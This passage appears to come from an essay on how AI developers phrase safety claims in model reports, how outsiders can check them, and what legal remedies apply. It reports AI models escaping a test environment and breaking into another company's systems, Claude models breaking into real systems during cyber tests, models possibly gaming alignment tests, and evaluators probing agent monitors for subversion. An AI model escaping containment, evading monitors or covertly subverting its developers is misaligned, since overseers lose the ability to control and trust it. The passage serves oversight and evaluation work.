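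The "five hours" in these headlines, and in Shanklin's (2026) *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, is the time of the fastest of 12 runs. Constantin reports that the median time was 15.4 hours and the median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Journalists presented the best result as typical, as a developer might with a benchmark score.

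AISI describes the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for networks like this one, and some conditions, such as the lack of internet access, even made the task harder. But the findings don't show that the models would succeed at least as often when attacking from outside a network with a security team on duty. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts a 95% lower bound of about 78% on its success rate, but only for this network and this head start. The model's ability to avoid detection was "not tested". AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from an existing foothold separately.

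An accurate headline would not have been much longer: "With safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra hacks a test network nobody was watching". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* did something similar for an earlier AISI result, with a summary saying that the model succeeded "only on a network with no active defenses in place". Leaving out the conditions can also lead someone who later learns about the set-up error to dismiss the whole result, even though the models still got through a hardened network in which nobody had planted a way through.

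### "Just tell us whether it's safe"

Ministers, customers and company boards have to make decisions, and they may see a list of conditions as a way of avoiding the question. They have a point, because developers can hide a bad result behind conditions, and a busy reader may remember none of them.

But a decision can be yes or no even when the evidence for it has conditions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, responded to AISI's report the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to 陈, the NCSC told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and that they should fix vulnerabilities within hours and retire old systems they can't maintain. None of the three conditions makes these firm instructions unreasonable. The NCSC expects openly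 available models to have similar abilities by 2027, and attackers could remove the safeguards from those models. But safeguards matter a great deal when a company is deciding whether to let its staff use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The developer can put the decision first and the evidence after it. For Model M, it might write: "We will give only vetted customers access until we have tested jailbreaks. With safeguards off, the model exceeded our threshold." A customer knows from the first sentence whether it can get access, and a critic can use the second to argue that the decision was wrong.

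A bare "yes, it's safe" gives critics nothing to check, and the developer that publishes it may also face legal liability if the claim is misleading. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly calls companies' current claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views.

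Careful wording can't make up for a missing test. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the existing alignment tests. A developer asked for a yes or no answer about this risk can still decide whether to release its model, but it should describe the risk as "not ruled out".

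## Checking a report and getting it corrected

Readers who doubt a developer's conclusion can check much of it using the model report and an earlier version of the developer's framework. Getting a fault corrected is harder, because the developer controls the evidence and the report.

### A procedure for readers

1. Find the claim. Copy the exact sentence that supports the release decision, and note whether it concerns a capability, a safeguard, the model's behaviour or bias. If the summary and the detailed chapter word it differently, copy both.
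2. List its conditions. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations has a useful list for claims that safeguards can withstand an attack: the behaviour tested, the safeguards in place, the attack strategy, the software used to carry it out, and the budget or effort allowed. Leave a blank for anything you can't find.
3. Compare the report with the registered plan. If there isn't one, use the previous model's report and the last version of the company's framework.
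4. Look for missing configurations and unexplained changes of metric. Typical signs are a test that has disappeared since the last report, a token budget far below what users can now buy, a switch from the best score to the average, and small groups merged into a larger one.
5. Ask the developer for the least favourable run, including runs on unreleased snapshots, and for the number of configurations it tried.
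6. Decide what the evidence supports. Write your own conclusion, using "not observed", "ruled out under stated resources", "not ruled out" or "not tested" where they fit, and compare it with the developer's.

A blank in the list doesn't prove that anyone hid something. Checks like COMPare's take hours, so a reader with a long model report should check one claim at a time.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

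Anthropic's report on its models as of 15 July is a good test of the procedure because an outside evaluator has also read the private version. In the report, Anthropic claims that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling in the pace of progress.

The claim is an estimate rather than a test score, so its conditions are the indicators it is based on, the period they cover and the margin of error. The quoted sentence states none of these. A reader should also check what has doubled, because researchers could write code twice as fast without the company's models improving twice as fast.

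Readers can compare the report with earlier versions of the policy fairly easily, because Anthropic lists the policy changes since its previous risk report, including July's change to this threshold. But there is no registered plan for measuring the speed-up, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff chose their indicators before seeing the results.

Anthropic covers unreleased models, which are often left out. Its task-based tests are weaker evidence than they used to be. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the best of them have saturated, and that the company kept its "low" rating for this risk but with noticeably less confidence.

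METR saw the least favourable figure, which an ordinary reader could only have asked for. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the research speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

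The evidence therefore supports a speed-up of about two, with a doubling "not ruled out". Anthropic's public wording was accurate about its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered most because the figure was so close to the threshold. This doesn't establish that the models had crossed the threshold, which also requires the overall pace to be increasing. METR thought it plausible that they had crossed it but considered the catastrophic risk low.

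Anthropic deserves credit for much of the rest. It raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous use, and revised its past rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment chapter splits its conclusion into eight numbered claims, most with their own level of confidence, so a critic can dispute one without disputing them all. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much the company revealed, provided it was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which a reader can't check from the public version.

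### What outside evaluators can see and say

Outside evaluators can compare the public text with the private evidence, but how much they can share depends on the terms of their access. METR's two autumn reviews of the same risk report had very different terms.

For the October review of the misalignment chapter, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic didn't use its right to veto or redact the review. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared far more but then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that could help other AI developers.

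So the October review was easy to publish in full partly because the reviewers had seen so little. In November METR could reach a better-informed conclusion, but readers have to take more of it on trust. METR handled this well. It was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a strong reason to let a second evaluator see it.

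Short visits also limit what assessors can conclude. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Three weeks were enough to show that specific weaknesses existed, but a finding of "no further problems" after six days would be weak evidence that none remained.

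An unwelcome finding could also lose an evaluator its next contract. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum would also exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the company, and it wants evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report. Anthropic's current evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. The partnership may not affect Accenture's findings, but it seems hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition on other business.

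An outside review can also help before the reviewers find anything. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which the models had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

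A report can also turn an outside review into general clearance. For example, it could easily shorten "An independent evaluator agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low" to "independently verified as safe". CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people, and cites New York City's hiring-audit law as an example of a system whose scope is too narrow. Readers should check a reviewer's claim with the same six steps.

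### Embedded evaluators and Apollo's four claims

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and see whatever senior staff doing similar work can see. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if nobody dealt with them.

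Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building embedded evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as checking claims and measuring a company's practices against a standard, and Apollo's proposal resembles the first half of that definition. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, began a pilot at OpenAI in November. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months.

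In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the four claims that the evaluators will assess. "Subversion" here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions.

| Claim | What could falsify it | What would still be uncertain after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | A training task that rewarded it | Tasks and checkpoints the team did not examine |
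| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | One reproducible case | Whether a stronger test would have succeeded |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One genuine attempt in the logs | Gaps in the logs, and attempts that looked like ordinary work |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A known case that the monitors miss | Kinds of reasoning that nobody thought to test |

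Like claims that a model lacks a capability, all four are much easier to disprove than to prove. So if Apollo finds nothing, it should report how likely its search was to catch a real case. It could estimate this by hiding known examples in the logs and counting how many its team finds.

Apollo's terms suit this purpose fairly well. It will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule could keep an important admission private, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

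When an evaluation starts from the developer's claims, the developer can protect itself by claiming very little, so evaluators should be able to add claims of their own, such as "the company reported every configuration it ran". Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots at OpenAI but argues that their selective access falls short of what the company's chief executive promised. METR, for example, will at first examine only one training run, although it is OpenAI's largest. Another of the four evaluators, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

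Evaluating several companies together makes it harder for any one of them to seek out a lenient reviewer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models. A single redaction statement covered all four companies.

### Whether companies act on findings

A correct finding has little effect if the developer ignores it. Casper and colleagues' *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026) examined 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, and Casper and colleagues classed 211 of them as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no adequate public response from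 the developer.

That percentage depends on a strict definition of a response. The response had to be specific and proportionate, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to attribute it publicly to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded, so the study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer fixed a risk, not that developers left 86% of the risks in place. Of the 211 findings, 40 led to some documented policy response from governments, but only one case involved binding action.

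METR's earlier work with Anthropic shows that a review can improve a report. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, then a version it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion. METR (2026) followed much the same process in May for the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Both times, it published its original and updated reviews with an account of the differences, so readers can see what Anthropic changed after the criticism.

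### What the law requires in December 2026

Several of the main legal rules can apply to a claim that omits the test conditions, though none was written to make developers state them.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Does it reach an overbroad safety claim? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Yes, if the claim is materially misleading and about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
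| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, for false statements by large developers about catastrophic risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Fines possible since August | Mostly indirectly, through reports to the regulator | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Inquiry under way | Yes, if the claim is likely to mislead consumers about something important to them | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 for each breach of it |

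SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, comes closest to banning a general clearance. Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. "Below the threshold" could be misleading even if it were true of three configurations out of five. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute, through certain kinds of incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't cover a claim that a hiring tool is fair. It also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined.

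SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but they have to describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the public and private versions later, as METR did.

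New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, with higher fines for repeat violations and a new oversight office. Both state laws could be short-lived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. The bill would override significant parts of state law.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Stating those conditions is close to STREAM's falsification condition. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. An overbroad sentence on a company's website may not break any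 rule in the code. The European Commission can fine a developer that gives misleading information in response to a formal request, and can restrict or withdraw a model.

The EU code also requires independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. In the United States, Charnock and colleagues point to Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Such an auditor could check whether a developer followed its published framework, but might not judge whether the developer's safety claims were too broad.

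The FTC's ban on deceptive practices is the broadest of these rules because it covers misleading omissions as well as false statements, and applies to claims about bias as well as catastrophic risk. In 2024 the agency accused IntelliVision, a facial-recognition company, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of gender and racial bias. The settlement imposed no fine, but it barred the company from making such claims without competent and reliable testing. A similar order against an AI developer would bar it from claiming that a model is generally safe without testing that supports the claim.

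CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). It has not announced that it considers any particular safety claim deceptive, and an inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

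### Ways to correct a published report

The easiest remedy is a correction. A reader who finds a fault should send the developer the exact sentence, the evidence against it and a proposed replacement, and ask for an answer within two weeks. If no answer comes, the reader can publish the letter and send it to the outside reviewers named in the report. A correction should give the date, keep the old wording visible, credit whoever found the error, and state whether any release decision depended on it. It should also reach the people who relied on the original. For example, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its cybersecurity incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked that statement back, so adding a note to a web page would not have been enough.

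Developers can ignore requests for corrections, as most of the journals did with COMPare's. Public scoring puts some pressure on them and can cover many companies with little effort, but developers can game a total score, as they could with STREAM. A public list of disputed claims would be more useful. Each entry would give the claim, the objection, the date and the developer's reply, or "no reply after 30 days". Customers could see a serious unanswered objection without interpreting a score.

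Conditions on release apply before any harm occurs. A large customer or a regulator might accept a model only for vetted users until the developer reports results for the missing configuration. This would affect the launch date, which a developer cares about much more than its reputation among careful readers. But someone has to judge quickly whether the missing test matters, and a mistake could delay a useful product. Neither California nor New York makes release depend on such approval, but buyers can still write the condition into their contracts.

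Fines deter misleading claims only if they are large compared with what the claims are worth. Suppose a developer earns $5 million a day from a new model, and an overbroad claim lets it avoid a ten-day delay for more testing. The developer gains $50 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so even if the state were certain to detect the violation, the fine would be at most 2% of the gain. If the developer's worldwide turnover is $10 billion, the maximum European fine is $300 million. The state fines probably matter more for the investigations and publicity that come with them than for their size.

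For an honest mistake, a correction within weeks is usually enough. If a report is missing a test that could reverse its verdict, conditions on release are appropriate. Large fines should be reserved for concealment.

### Would penalties make developers disclose less?

A developer that faces fines for misleading statements can protect itself by saying less. Its lawyers might cut a ten-page account of limitations to "we conducted appropriate testing", which is hard to disprove. Outsiders would then know less than they do now. Anthropic's August report gave more detail than the company had to publish, including about the classifier gap. If regulators penalized every such admission, Anthropic's competitors would learn to admit less.

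The worry that developers would stop reporting is reasonable, but it is unclear how strong the effect would be. Reporting of antidepressant trials improved under compulsory registration, but drug companies could not stop reporting because they needed the regulator's approval. AI developers in the United States do not need such approval, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

The best protection is to penalise omissions too. If a law lists the items that a developer must report, including every configuration and the least favourable result, a developer that leaves one out is no better off than if it had reported it. SB 53 does this only weakly, since a "summary" of an assessment can be very short. A law could also waive the penalty for errors in a report that the developer finds and promptly corrects, and raise it for errors the developer knew about and hid. The waiver should not cover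 any underlying harm, or a developer could excuse a dangerous release by admitting to it afterwards.

A good-faith exemption like California's also encourages candour, but it could protect a developer that sincerely believed the result of a careless test. Courts will have to decide what was "reasonable in the circumstances", and a registered plan and complete logs would help them. If Model M's developer knew about the 34% run when it wrote "below the threshold", it could hardly call that statement reasonable. If it had instead stopped testing at 1M tokens, a court would have to ask why it chose that budget.
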